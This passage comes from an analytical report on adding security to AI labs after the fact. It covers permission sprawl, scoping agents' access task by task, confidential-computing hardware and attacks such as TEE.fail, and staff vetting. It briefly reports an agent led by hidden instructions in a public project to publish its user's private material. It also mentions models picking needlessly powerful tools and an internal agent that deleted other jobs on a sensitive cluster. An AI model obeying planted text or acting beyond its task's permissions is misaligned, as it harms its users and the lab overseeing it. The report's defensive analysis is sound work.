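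The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction ended up inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so it stopped running. Somebody noticed because the fault broke a feature. If the missing instruction had been a permission check, users would have seen no broken feature to report.

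Andrew Kelley (2026) argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that tests which had missed so many faults in the old code couldn't show that a million unreviewed lines were sound. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun, while Sumner works for the company whose model wrote the code, so neither is neutral. Sumner says he read much of the new code alongside the original. Tests also only need to show that a translation behaves like the original, and old faults that survive leave users no worse off. But Kelley is right about security, because attackers look for situations that nobody thought to test.

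Besides running the old tests, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. It also ran Bun's parsers for code and data files 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. This work is good evidence that the program is safer than it would otherwise be, but it isn't strict verification. That would require a mathematical proof that the program can never do certain things, and even such a proof would cover only the dangers somebody has thought to specify.

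After the rewrite, Bun still depends on a JavaScript engine, a database and an encryption library that other people maintain. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, mentions that fixes from Bun's October security advisories included an updated decoder for compressed data and the removal of a compromised root certificate, which programs use to check whom to trust online. No choice of programming language would have prevented the certificate problem. Agents do make it cheaper for a lab to write its own replacements for outside software, as RAND proposed for SL5, but those replacements would lack the years of wide use that expose flaws.

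### What agents add to the debt

When agents write code quickly, human review becomes the bottleneck. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code, although colleagues reviewed the work. At a careful 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read it all, well over a year of full-time work.

Bun's queue of proposed changes shows how quickly unreviewed work can build up. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) counted 1,277 open proposals from the project's AI bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, up about 67 a day. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* found more than 5,000 open proposals on the project. Some of them presumably repair real faults, and the release fixed over 2,900 issues. But a repair doesn't protect anyone until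 it is approved, and an attacker can read the public queue to find weak points.

Labs can also have AI review the code, which keeps up with the volume. Anthropic already has automated reviewers check changes to its infrastructure before they take effect. But a reviewer built on the model that wrote the code may miss the same problems, and engineers may gradually lose track of how their own systems work. A lab might then have perfect records of who changed what, but nobody who could explain why a connection exists.

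How much debt agents add depends partly on the work they get. Microsoft tried a coding agent for ten months on .NET, a large, widely used software platform. According to daily.dev, engineers accepted 535 of the agent's 878 proposals. The agent did well on narrow, mechanical tasks and best at cleaning up or removing code, where it succeeded about 85% of the time. It had trouble with architectural judgment, and reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck. A lab could therefore start by having agents delete unused branches, old configurations and expired firewall exceptions, which would leave less to secure and less for people to review.

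## Whether broad access can be withdrawn once work depends on it

A lab can rebuild its network and still give most of its staff access to most of its contents. Permission sprawl is the build-up of access rights beyond what people and programs use. It is a form of security debt that grows even when nobody writes code.

### How permissions pile up

Suppose an engineer joins a lab during a large training run. Her manager doesn't know which storage folders she will need, so he copies the permissions of a colleague who has been there for three years. A year later she moves to another team, which gives her new access on her first day. Her old team may still have questions for her, so it leaves the old access in place, and after a few months everyone forgets about it.

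Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, each with ten access grants, all of which they need. Each year, each person gains five grants and loses one, but still needs only ten. After five years, each person has 30 grants and the company has 30,000, of which 20,000 are surplus. If the company removed all 20,000 at once but changed nothing else, it would have 4,000 surplus grants after one year and 20,000 after five.

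Cloud services make the problem worse. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) explains that cloud companies offer hundreds of services, each with its own list of permitted actions. Developers in a hurry often use a wildcard, a symbol that grants every action. On Amazon's main storage service, one wildcard covers 106 actions. A careful policy can also become too broad over time if the cloud company introduces finer permissions and the developers don't adopt them.

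### Why an account reaches further than its own list

Companies usually give permissions to groups instead of individuals, and put groups inside other groups. Suppose an employee belongs to three groups, each of those belongs to two larger ones, and each of the larger ones belongs to two more. If none of the groups overlap and each grants five permissions, she has the permissions of 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 groups, or 105 permissions in total, but her account page shows only three group names.

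Stored credentials extend her reach again. A program that runs overnight can't type a password, so it uses a service account, an account for software, whose key sits in a file or a settings page. Anyone who can read the key can act as that account. If the engineer can read the settings of a backup program, and the backup program can read the model weights, then so can she, although neither her own list nor her groups' lists mention weights. In general,

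reach of account a = a's own permissions + the reach of every account that a can act as

Team members also share credentials, so the records show only that "the data team" opened a file. The company can't tell which of the team's 15 members opened it or which of them still need access.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve someone else's request to open it. The same is true of a human manager. Reviewers who check permissions one by one can miss this kind of power because it doesn't appear as access.

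Service accounts are numerous and easy to forget. Microsoft (2023) reported that software accounts outnumbered human accounts ten to one, that 80% of the software accounts were inactive, and that they used less than 5% of their permissions. These are a vendor's figures, but the pattern is plausible because HR tells someone to close an employee's account when she leaves, while nothing similar happens when a program is no longer needed.

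### How much granted access goes unused

Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions developers had granted with the permissions needed in 789 open-source applications built for Amazon's cloud. Their software read each application's code, listed its requests to cloud services, and looked up the minimum permission for each request. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. About 48% had more than they needed, and 89% gave every part of the program the same permissions. In one task-management application, each of five functions needed one permission but had six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

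The averages show a much larger gap, with 683 permissions granted for every 2.4 needed, but they are less reliable. A minority of applications with wildcards push them up, and the paper's introduction gives different averages, about 419 and 1.6. The sample consists of public projects, where permissions may be set more or less carefully than in a company's internal systems. Reading the code finds requests that a program makes only once a year, which watching the program run might miss, but it can miss permissions that the program uses indirectly.

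Vendors report even larger gaps between the permissions accounts have and those they use. Microsoft analyzed more than 500 risk assessments covering its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's, and found that accounts actively used 1% of their permissions, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023). Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share at 2%, using data from customers of its permission-management product. Because Microsoft sells that product, it had a commercial reason to present the problem as large.

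It is also unclear what the 2% is a share of. The 2024 report counts 209 million accounts but only 51,000 permissions, so it must be counting kinds of permission rather than individual grants. Microsoft (2021) similarly described more than 40,000 permissions that companies *can* grant. An administrator with one very broad role may have thousands of these and use 50. The unused permissions are dangerous if someone steals her password, but they all came from one careless decision.

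None of these samples comes from an AI lab, but they suggest that a company can remove much of the access it has granted without stopping anyone's work, because nobody uses that access. Access that people use every day is harder to remove.

### Twitter's production environment

Twitter's daily work came to depend on broad access. The company hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, as head of security in November 2020, partly because of a serious hack that summer, and dismissed him in January 2022. Fortune (2022) reports that he sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a complaint of more than 200 pages that July, and that he claimed about half of the company's 7,000 employees had access to sensitive user data.

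Zatko tried to withdraw some of this access after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He worried that an employee who sympathized with the rioters might tamper with the platform, so he wanted to limit who could change the production environment, the live systems that users rely on (CNN, 2022). By his account, "it was impossible to protect the production environment" because every engineer had access and nobody recorded who went in or what they did there (Malwarebytes' *Twitter security under scrutiny after former executive turns whistleblower*).

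According to his disclosures, the access was hard to remove because Twitter had no separate test environment, so engineers built and tested software on the live systems with real data. If Zatko had removed their access, they could not have released anything. The company would have had to build a test environment with realistic but harmless data and move the engineers' work there before closing the live systems to most of them.

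These allegations come from an executive whom Twitter said it fired for ineffective leadership and poor performance. If he did perform poorly, a better manager might have achieved more in the same 14 months. The case suggests that a company can't withdraw broad access in the few days after an alarming event if it has neither logs nor another place for people to work, though it doesn't prove that withdrawing the access was impossible.

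An AI lab's closest equivalent to a test environment is a smaller or less sensitive model, like the ones researchers would use to prepare experiments in the SL5 design. Such a model is less useful when the behavior they want to study appears only in the strongest model.

### Taking access back

A company usually withdraws access in four steps. Take the one with 30,000 grants.

1. **Record what people use.** The company logs every use of every permission for, say, 90 days. It has to replace shared credentials with individual ones first, or the log will show that somebody needs a permission without showing who. Suppose the log shows that people used 9,000 of the grants.

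2. **Remove what they don't use.** That leaves 21,000 candidates. Some will be for rare tasks, such as closing the annual accounts or restoring a broken system. If 1% turn out to be necessary, the company will get 210 complaints. It can keep these manageable by suspending 1,000 grants at a time, which produces about ten complaints per batch, and by restoring a suspended grant within minutes when someone needs it. For emergencies it can keep a few powerful accounts that set off an alarm whenever anyone uses them.

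3. **Put a time limit on the rest.** A permission that someone uses for two hours a week is normally in force for all 168. If she has to switch it on for each session, it is in force for about 1.2% of the week. Time limits also stop the pile from growing back. If each of the five new grants a year expired after three months, a person would hold only 1.25 of them at any time, on average, however long she stayed.

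4. **Require a second person for the most sensitive access.** If 1,000 employees each made two requests a day and a colleague spent three minutes on each, the approvals would take 100 hours a day, the work of more than 12 people. If the rule covered only the weights and produced 50 requests a day, it would take two and a half hours.

Anthropic already uses the fourth step for weights and has reduced standing access. It also lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights, so a stolen password isn't enough by itself.

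The first two steps are the easiest, and they mostly remove access that nobody will miss. The last two change how people work every day and depend on approvers who understand what they are approving. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Users who approve that many probably aren't reading each request closely, though most of the requests may have been reasonable.

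### Work whose needs keep changing

These steps suit work that repeats. A payroll clerk needs the same access every month, so a log of her past work is a good guide to what she will need. But a researcher may spend one week examining a model's internals, the next comparing saved copies from another team's training run, and the third finding out why an experiment failed. Her log covers finished work, so it is a poor guide to the access she will need next.

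If each new access request takes a day, an employee will probably ask for everything she might need in the next three months. Her manager will find it quicker to approve one long list than 20 short ones, so the lab will again have broad standing access, now with formal approval.

Companies have generally dealt with changing needs by granting access by role instead of by task, so everyone with the title "research engineer" gets whatever research engineers tend to need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that they settled for this because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An AI agent's task, however, arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions when it assigns the work. As a lab moves more of its research from people to agents, it could limit more of its access task by task.

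For now, many agents act with the full rights of the person who started them. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that uses a common type of access key to connect to GitHub, where many programmers store their code. The user asks for a summary of the open problems in one project. The task requires two read-only tools, but the key gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every project the user can reach.

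The user may have had those rights for years without doing any harm, because she never thought about most of them. An agent tries things faster, and instructions hidden in the material it reads can mislead it. In a case that Parkinson and colleagues cite, text in a public project reportedly led an agent to publish material from its user's private projects. Agents also don't reliably choose the safer tool. In a test of 544 scenarios, six of 11 models picked a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases where a weaker one would have worked.

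A narrower key would have prevented the leak, but the user's next task might be to repair a program, which requires permission to change it. Parkinson and colleagues propose to let the agent's access expand and shrink. It would start with very little and pay for more out of a limited budget, and the extra access would expire. Their suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's permissions. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

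s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. For instance, an agent should never combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. With one of the three, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. Giving up access to the data doesn't reset the count, because the agent has already read it.

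This is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues say how well it works is an open question. A research agent could quickly reach the limit because it might need to read papers from the web, inspect an unreleased model and save its results elsewhere. The lab would have to split such a job among several agents and control what they pass to each other.

Software that sets permissions for each task can also make mistakes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include requests beyond what the user intended. It recommends judging these systems by how often they wrongly refuse access and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Measuring wrongful refusals and user burden would also show whether researchers could tolerate these systems.

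Labs are coming to depend on agents that have broad access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but now grants such access routinely, and that its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, warns that if a company refuses to allow agents, employees will connect them anyway and the company will have no record of what the agents do. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but employees do often work around rules that slow them down. Limiting agents' access would be easier for a lab now than after another year of building its routines around them.

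### What a contractor's key could reach

The key that a few contractors obtained at Anthropic in April 2026 is an example of excess access at a lab. The Next Web reports that the access stayed open for weeks and that, for about two of them, it included Mythos Preview without filters for dangerous biology questions. The contractors didn't reach customer data or the company's core networks, and ai.rud.is reports that their access ran through the vendors' environment rather than the system that serves customers.

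Other barriers limited the damage. But the key gave access to more than the contractors' tasks required, and that access apparently grew when a stronger model became available. A key tied to one named model would have exposed only that model, even with the same flaw. A lab could restrict contractors' keys this way without slowing research much, because contractors who rate a model's answers have far more predictable needs than researchers do.

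Access to a model is worth much less to a rival than its weights, but it still has value. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would worry most about distillation. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

News organizations had described something similar that month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic told AFP that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). This may well be the same incident, but the public accounts don't confirm it.

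The internal agent that deleted other jobs on a sensitive cluster also had more rights than its task needed.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

A lab can list its own employees and contractors, but its models also run on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promises to protect its weights against corporate spies but not against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their access to the systems that process weights. The promise covers staff at those three companies only if they don't count as insiders.

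Critics read "insiders" as Anthropic's own people. On that reading, a team of spies at a cloud company would count as ordinary corporate spies, and Anthropic would have promised to stop them. The critics doubt that Anthropic could, because such a team might have the support of the cloud company's executives and unlimited physical access to the machines.

Anthropic staff have answered that the category can include people at partner companies, and that the company protects its models to the same standard in every cloud. One employee had understood it to mean people with *authorized* access to the weights, and couldn't explain why the definition refers to access to systems instead. Under that narrower reading, Anthropic has promised to stop a data center technician who lacks authorized access, but the promise is much weaker if the exclusion covers everyone who can get at the machines. One critic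 estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access.

People also disagree about what a cloud company's staff can technically do. Amazon says it designed its servers so that its employees can't read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. That is good evidence that a technician couldn't simply log in and copy a model, but weaker evidence that the design would stop a skilled team that can open the machine and attach its own equipment. Critics note that Anthropic itself has published a paper on what data centers would need to withstand physical attacks, which suggests that many don't have it yet.

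The cloud company can also change permissions by mistake. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a standard policy for its support service, which was only supposed to see descriptions of the files. Customers had no direct control over the policy.

A lab could narrow the dispute by publishing how many people at each company can access machines that process its weights, and which of them can do so without the lab's approval. It can withdraw its own employees' access by changing a setting. To restrict the people who run the machines, it has to rely on contracts, the cloud company's own controls, or chips that keep the weights secret from their operators.

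## Whether accelerators already bought set the pace

A lab that wants to keep its weights secret from the people who run its machines needs chips with certain security features, and nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. Labs and cloud companies have already spent many billions of dollars on accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. But a lab may be able to improve its security long before these chips wear out, because manufacturers can add some protections through updates, and a fast-growing lab soon has more new chips than old ones.

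### What has to be in the chip

A server's ordinary processor (the CPU) and its software, together called the host, load a model's weights into the accelerator and give it work. On an unprotected machine, the host can also read the weights back, so anyone who controls the host can copy the model. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the wires or gets hold of the hardware.

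Most of this depends on giving each chip an identity. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, where software can't read it, and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. A program that imitates the chip can't produce those signatures. Nobody can safely add such a key later, because whoever installed it could have kept a copy.

The chip uses its key for attestation, which proves to a distant computer what code the chip is running. As it starts up, the chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs it with the key. The lab sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the fingerprint matches that of a firmware version it trusts. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this is typically a single check at startup, so it doesn't delay the work that follows.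 A manufacturer can add or improve attestation with new firmware, provided the chip already has the secret key.

Firmware can sometimes also block the host from accessing the accelerator's memory. This works only if the chip has a component that decides which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the firmware controls that component in a way the host can't override.

Encrypted links between accelerators are harder to add. Large models run on many accelerators that constantly exchange data, and an attacker could tap the connections. Software can encrypt this data, but only slowly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second between a CPU and an accelerator, with roughly one processor core doing the encryption. The links in NVIDIA's newest rack have a total capacity of 260 terabytes per second,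 according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. That is about 3.6 terabytes per second for each of the rack's 72 accelerators, or 360 times the measured rate, so only dedicated circuits are likely to keep up.

No update can make a chip resist physical tampering. The weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so someone who opens the chip might be able to read them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect such an attempt and, if necessary, erase their secrets. A guarded room can partly make up for the lack of this feature by keeping most attackers away from the hardware.

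### What NVIDIA, Google and Amazon offer

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper accelerators in 2023. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what Hopper and the next generation, Blackwell, can do. The table compares these capabilities with the draft standard.

| Protection | Hopper | Blackwell | Could an update add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
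| Secret key in the chip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the key is there |
| Memory closed to the host | Only with a protected CPU | Only with a protected CPU | Sometimes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | No | Yes, for up to eight | Probably not at full speed |
| Resistance to tampering | Against basic attacks | Against basic attacks | No |

The biggest gap in NVIDIA's protection is that it depends on the CPU. It works only with Intel or AMD processors that can run a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer that the operator can't read. If an attacker breaks the CPU's protection, the accelerator's memory is no longer safe either. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to enforce its own rules. Depending on the CPU also makes retrofitting harder, because a lab with older CPUs must replace them before it can use features its accelerators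 already have.

NVIDIA has improved the security of its chips after selling them. After the 2023 launch, it released a mode that protects eight Hopper accelerators working together, although the links between them stay unencrypted. In August 2025, it changed its firmware to enable a confidential mode on Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025). Both updates presumably relied on circuits that the chips already had.

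The newest generation, Rubin, removes the limit of eight accelerators. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. A lab that buys one has to trust NVIDIA's CPUs instead of Intel's or AMD's. Large training runs use many racks, so the lab must find another way to protect the traffic between them.

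Outsiders can't fully check these protections. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, pieced the design together from experiments and incomplete documents because only one component had public source code. It offers reasoned speculation about the parts the experiments couldn't reach. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The lab would check, for example, that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

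Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and have published less about the protections inside them. In November 2025, Google announced a service that runs its Gemini models on its TPUs in sealed environments, where it said even Google couldn't see users' data. In 2024, Amazon said it planned an encrypted path into its Trainium2 chips that would also protect communication between devices. Gekker and colleagues list Trainium and Amazon's Nitro system among the hardware that people can already use for confidential computing.

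TPUs and Trainium therefore seem to have some of the five protections. It isn't clear from these statements whether the accelerator enforces them or relies on the server around it, and the draft standard faults Blackwell on this point. Renting TPUs also raises a problem of trust, because Google both vouches for the chips and runs the machines. If a lab rents NVIDIA chips from Google instead, Google still runs the machines but NVIDIA vouches for the chips.

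### Taking the CPU out of the trusted parts

In an experiment at Huawei, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (*Ascend-CC*, 2024) changed just the firmware of an existing accelerator, the Ascend 910A, so that a model's owner has to trust only the accelerator.

The owner first encrypts the weights with a key shared with the chip. The host copies the encrypted file into the accelerator's memory, which it can still access, but it can't read the weights. When the host issues the command to run the model, the chip cuts off the host's access to that memory. The chip decrypts the weights only after checking that the program and the order of operations are the approved ones. It also encrypts the answer before the host can collect it.

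The chip must close its memory to the host before decrypting the weights, or the host could copy them in between. If the chip can't confirm that it has shut the host out, it stops. Checking the order of operations also stops the host from inserting an extra instruction that copies some of the weights into the answer.

The protection slowed the models very little. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, a model with eight billion parameters ran 0.03% slower and one with 125 million ran 0.9% slower. But the smaller model ran 16% slower when it received only 50 tokens, because encryption took up a larger share of the shorter job.

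Dhar and colleagues used models that fit on one accelerator, so they didn't test encrypted links between accelerators. They also left out side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. Their work was easier because the 910A already had a secret key and a component for controlling access to its memory, and because Huawei could change its own firmware. A lab can't change the firmware on chips it has bought from NVIDIA, because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. So even a protection that needs no new circuits may have to wait until the manufacturer decides to provide it.

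### Cheap attacks on expensive protection

Relying on the CPU became a more obvious problem in October 2025, when researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called *TEE.fail*. The attacker puts a device between a server's CPU and its memory to study the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. Although the traffic is encrypted, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases including the keys for attestation, even on fully updated machines.

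An attacker with an attestation key can forge a report that a machine is protected. A lab that believed the report would send the decryption key for its weights to a machine whose operator can read everything. The researchers showed that stolen CPU keys could undermine NVIDIA's protection in this way, so an attacker may not need to break the accelerator.

TEE.fail extends WireTap, an earlier attack by the same researchers. WireTap and a related attack, Battering RAM, had become public a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both worked on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the type in current servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM among the papers at a major 2026 security conference.

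Intel (2025) said that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain outside the scope of its protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but their goals for NVIDIA's system include preventing leaks through devices inserted on memory connections, which is how TEE.fail works. NVIDIA relies on CPU makers to protect that memory, and Intel doesn't promise to protect it against someone with such a device.

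Confidential computing still helps against a hacker who has taken over the host remotely, because TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. A lab with its own guarded building can make that access difficult to get, but in a rented data center, the cloud company's technicians already have it. A lab that adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting those technicians still has to either trust them or control who enters the room.

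Better hardware could eventually remove this weakness. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing hardware that resists tampering by states would take 18 months to four years. They propose a module that would keep the weights sealed and perform only the operations needed to run a model. Today's protected systems have dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would have far fewer components, but Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from being ready.

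### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on a server with eight Blackwell accelerators, first with the protection on and then off. The protection made models run about 1% to 3% slower when they had configured the software well, and 30% to 40% slower when the software was badly suited.

The difference comes mainly from how the CPU sends work to the accelerator. Encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each task sent, however small. In one artificial test, the CPU sent about 181 tasks for each step of the model's work, and the protection raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the CPU sent the whole step as a single bundle, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

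Companies may be able to turn on the protection without changing their code, as NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says, but a lab could then lose a third of its capacity until its engineers adjust the software. In its own test on a newer Blackwell accelerator, NVIDIA measured losses of 1% to 7.5% across 14 settings, with an average of just under 4%.

Training slows down more, because accelerators exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 13% loss of speed, all of it from encrypting that exchange. At a 12% loss, a training run takes about 14% more machine time, which would add $68 million to a $500 million run. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect, so a run on thousands of accelerators could slow down more.

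Protection also interferes with some of the tools engineers use to find slow code, because those tools could reveal what is in protected memory. NVIDIA provides a separate development mode where the tools work. A lab could use this mode to tune its software on a less sensitive model before moving to the one it wants to protect.

### How long old chips stay in use

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so their accounts roughly show how long they plan to keep it. In early 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft assumed six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon had just cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI.

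These figures cover ordinary servers as well as AI machines, and a company can keep using equipment after its accounts value it at nothing. In November 2025 the Google executive in charge of AI infrastructure said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used. If Hopper chips stay in use as long, those installed in 2023 could still be running in 2031 without encrypted links between them.

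Scrapping chips early would be expensive. If a company bought $10 billion of accelerators and planned to use them for six years, scrapping them after two would mean writing off about $6.7 billion. A lab that rents its chips can avoid that loss by switching when its contract ends, if the cloud company has newer ones available. A lab that owns its chips could keep them and use them for different work.

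### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose a lab's total capacity grows by a factor of G each year, it never retires a chip, and every chip it buys from now on has the missing feature. After t years, the older chips make up

1 ÷ Gᵗ

of its capacity. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the older chips would make up 19% of the lab's capacity after two years. If a shortage of money or electricity reduced G to 1.3, they would still make up 59%.

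The lab doesn't have to wait until the older chips are a negligible share. It only needs enough new ones for its sensitive work. If that work takes up a share x of its capacity, the lab can move all of it to new chips after

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − x)) ÷ ln G

years.

| Share of capacity doing sensitive work | Wait if G is 2.3 | Wait if G is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 2.6 years |
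| 80% | 1.9 years | 6.1 years |

The older chips could run earlier models for customers, prepare data or handle small experiments. The draft standard allows this because lower-risk models can run outside the weight enclaves, the isolated areas that hold the protected weights. With the old chips still in use, the lab would lose little computing power, but it could no longer move jobs freely between the two groups of chips.

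How well this works depends mostly on x. A lab that uses its best model only for internal research may be near the top of the table, while one that also sells that model to millions of customers, or runs thousands of copies of it to do research, may be near the bottom. Location matters too, because a large training run needs many accelerators close together, so new chips scattered across five sites might not be enough for such a run.

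Retiring old chips matters mainly when capacity grows slowly. After six years, those chips would make up less than 1% of total capacity if it grew 2.3-fold a year, but 21% if it grew 1.3-fold a year.

All of these waits begin when chips with the feature go on sale. If that is d years away, the lab has to keep buying chips without the feature until then, and the unprotected share after t years is 1 ÷ Gᵗ⁻ᵈ instead. Fast growth is a disadvantage during those d years. A lab that grows 2.3-fold a year while it waits three years for a feature ends up with 12 times the unprotected capacity it started with.

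For example, if tamper resistance against state attackers takes 18 months to four years to develop and then goes straight into every new chip, a lab whose computing capacity grows 2.3-fold a year would have it in half that capacity after 28 to 58 months. The chips the lab already owned would account for only ten of those months. If capacity grew 1.3-fold a year, the old chips would add 32 months, which could be as long as the development itself.

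For encrypted links across a whole rack, d is already zero. A lab that buys accelerators without these links for its most sensitive work takes on new security debt.

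## Whether an existing research workforce can be vetted afterwards

A lab still has to trust the people who approve access to the weights and know how it trains its models, however good its chips are. Many of them joined before anyone thought of the lab as a target for spies, so vetting them now would also mean adding security after the fact.

An employee who fails a background check may have already spent three years learning the lab's methods. The lab can close her accounts in an afternoon, but she will still know those methods, whereas an applicant who fails the check leaves knowing almost nothing about the lab.

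Existing researchers took their jobs without agreeing to intrusive checks, and they can leave if a lab introduces them. Most leading labs have their headquarters in California, where courts won't enforce most noncompete agreements. Suppose a lab asks 1,000 researchers to accept the checks and 3% resign. Thirty people, nearly all of them honest, then take its research secrets to rivals. Those rivals would mostly be other American companies, which is better than the secrets going to a foreign state, but their security may be no stronger than the lab's.

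Many of these researchers also come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated in another country. Some are now US citizens, so the share of foreign nationals is lower. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign staff from using them until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

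### The five sensitivity levels

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the most detailed public plan for vetting AI lab staff. It assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) based on the job's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in the same disclosure form, but the other obligations increase with the level.

| Level | What the lab adds |
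|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and her references, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

At SenL-1, the lab repeats the checks every 18 months, compared with every 13 months at SenL-5. It also repeats them when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. If a problem begins at a random point in a 13-month cycle, the next scheduled check comes six and a half months later on average.

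A lab can give existing staff provisional access while it vets them, provided other safeguards make up for the missing check. Without this rule, a running lab's most important work would stop on the first day of vetting. But everyone the vetting program is meant to examine would have provisional access. California law may also make restrictions on former employees hard to enforce, apart from the duty to keep secrets.

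### What a private employer can find out

The US government vets people for suitability for employment, positions of public trust, and eligibility for security clearances or sensitive posts, according to a RAND guide for applicants. For a clearance, investigators can search FBI and intelligence agency files. Lying on the vetting form is a federal crime.

A private lab can check court records, degrees, past jobs and sanctions lists, and it can interview people who agree to talk. It can't search intelligence files for an employee's name. If an employee lies on the vetting form, the lab can usually only dismiss them. A skilled spy with a clean record is therefore likely to pass.

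The law also limits how a lab can use what it finds. When an employer in California hires an outside firm to investigate someone, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security quotes a specialist in economic espionage who told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. A lab could avoid some of these rules by using its own investigators, but it would have to build that team first.

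Federal civil rights law bars employers from treating people worse because of their national origin, and immigration law forbids many kinds of discrimination by citizenship. Both have exceptions for certain government security requirements, but a lab can't create such an exception through its own policy. A lab would face less legal risk by asking everyone in a given role the same questions about conduct, such as undisclosed foreign income, than by investigating only its Chinese employees.

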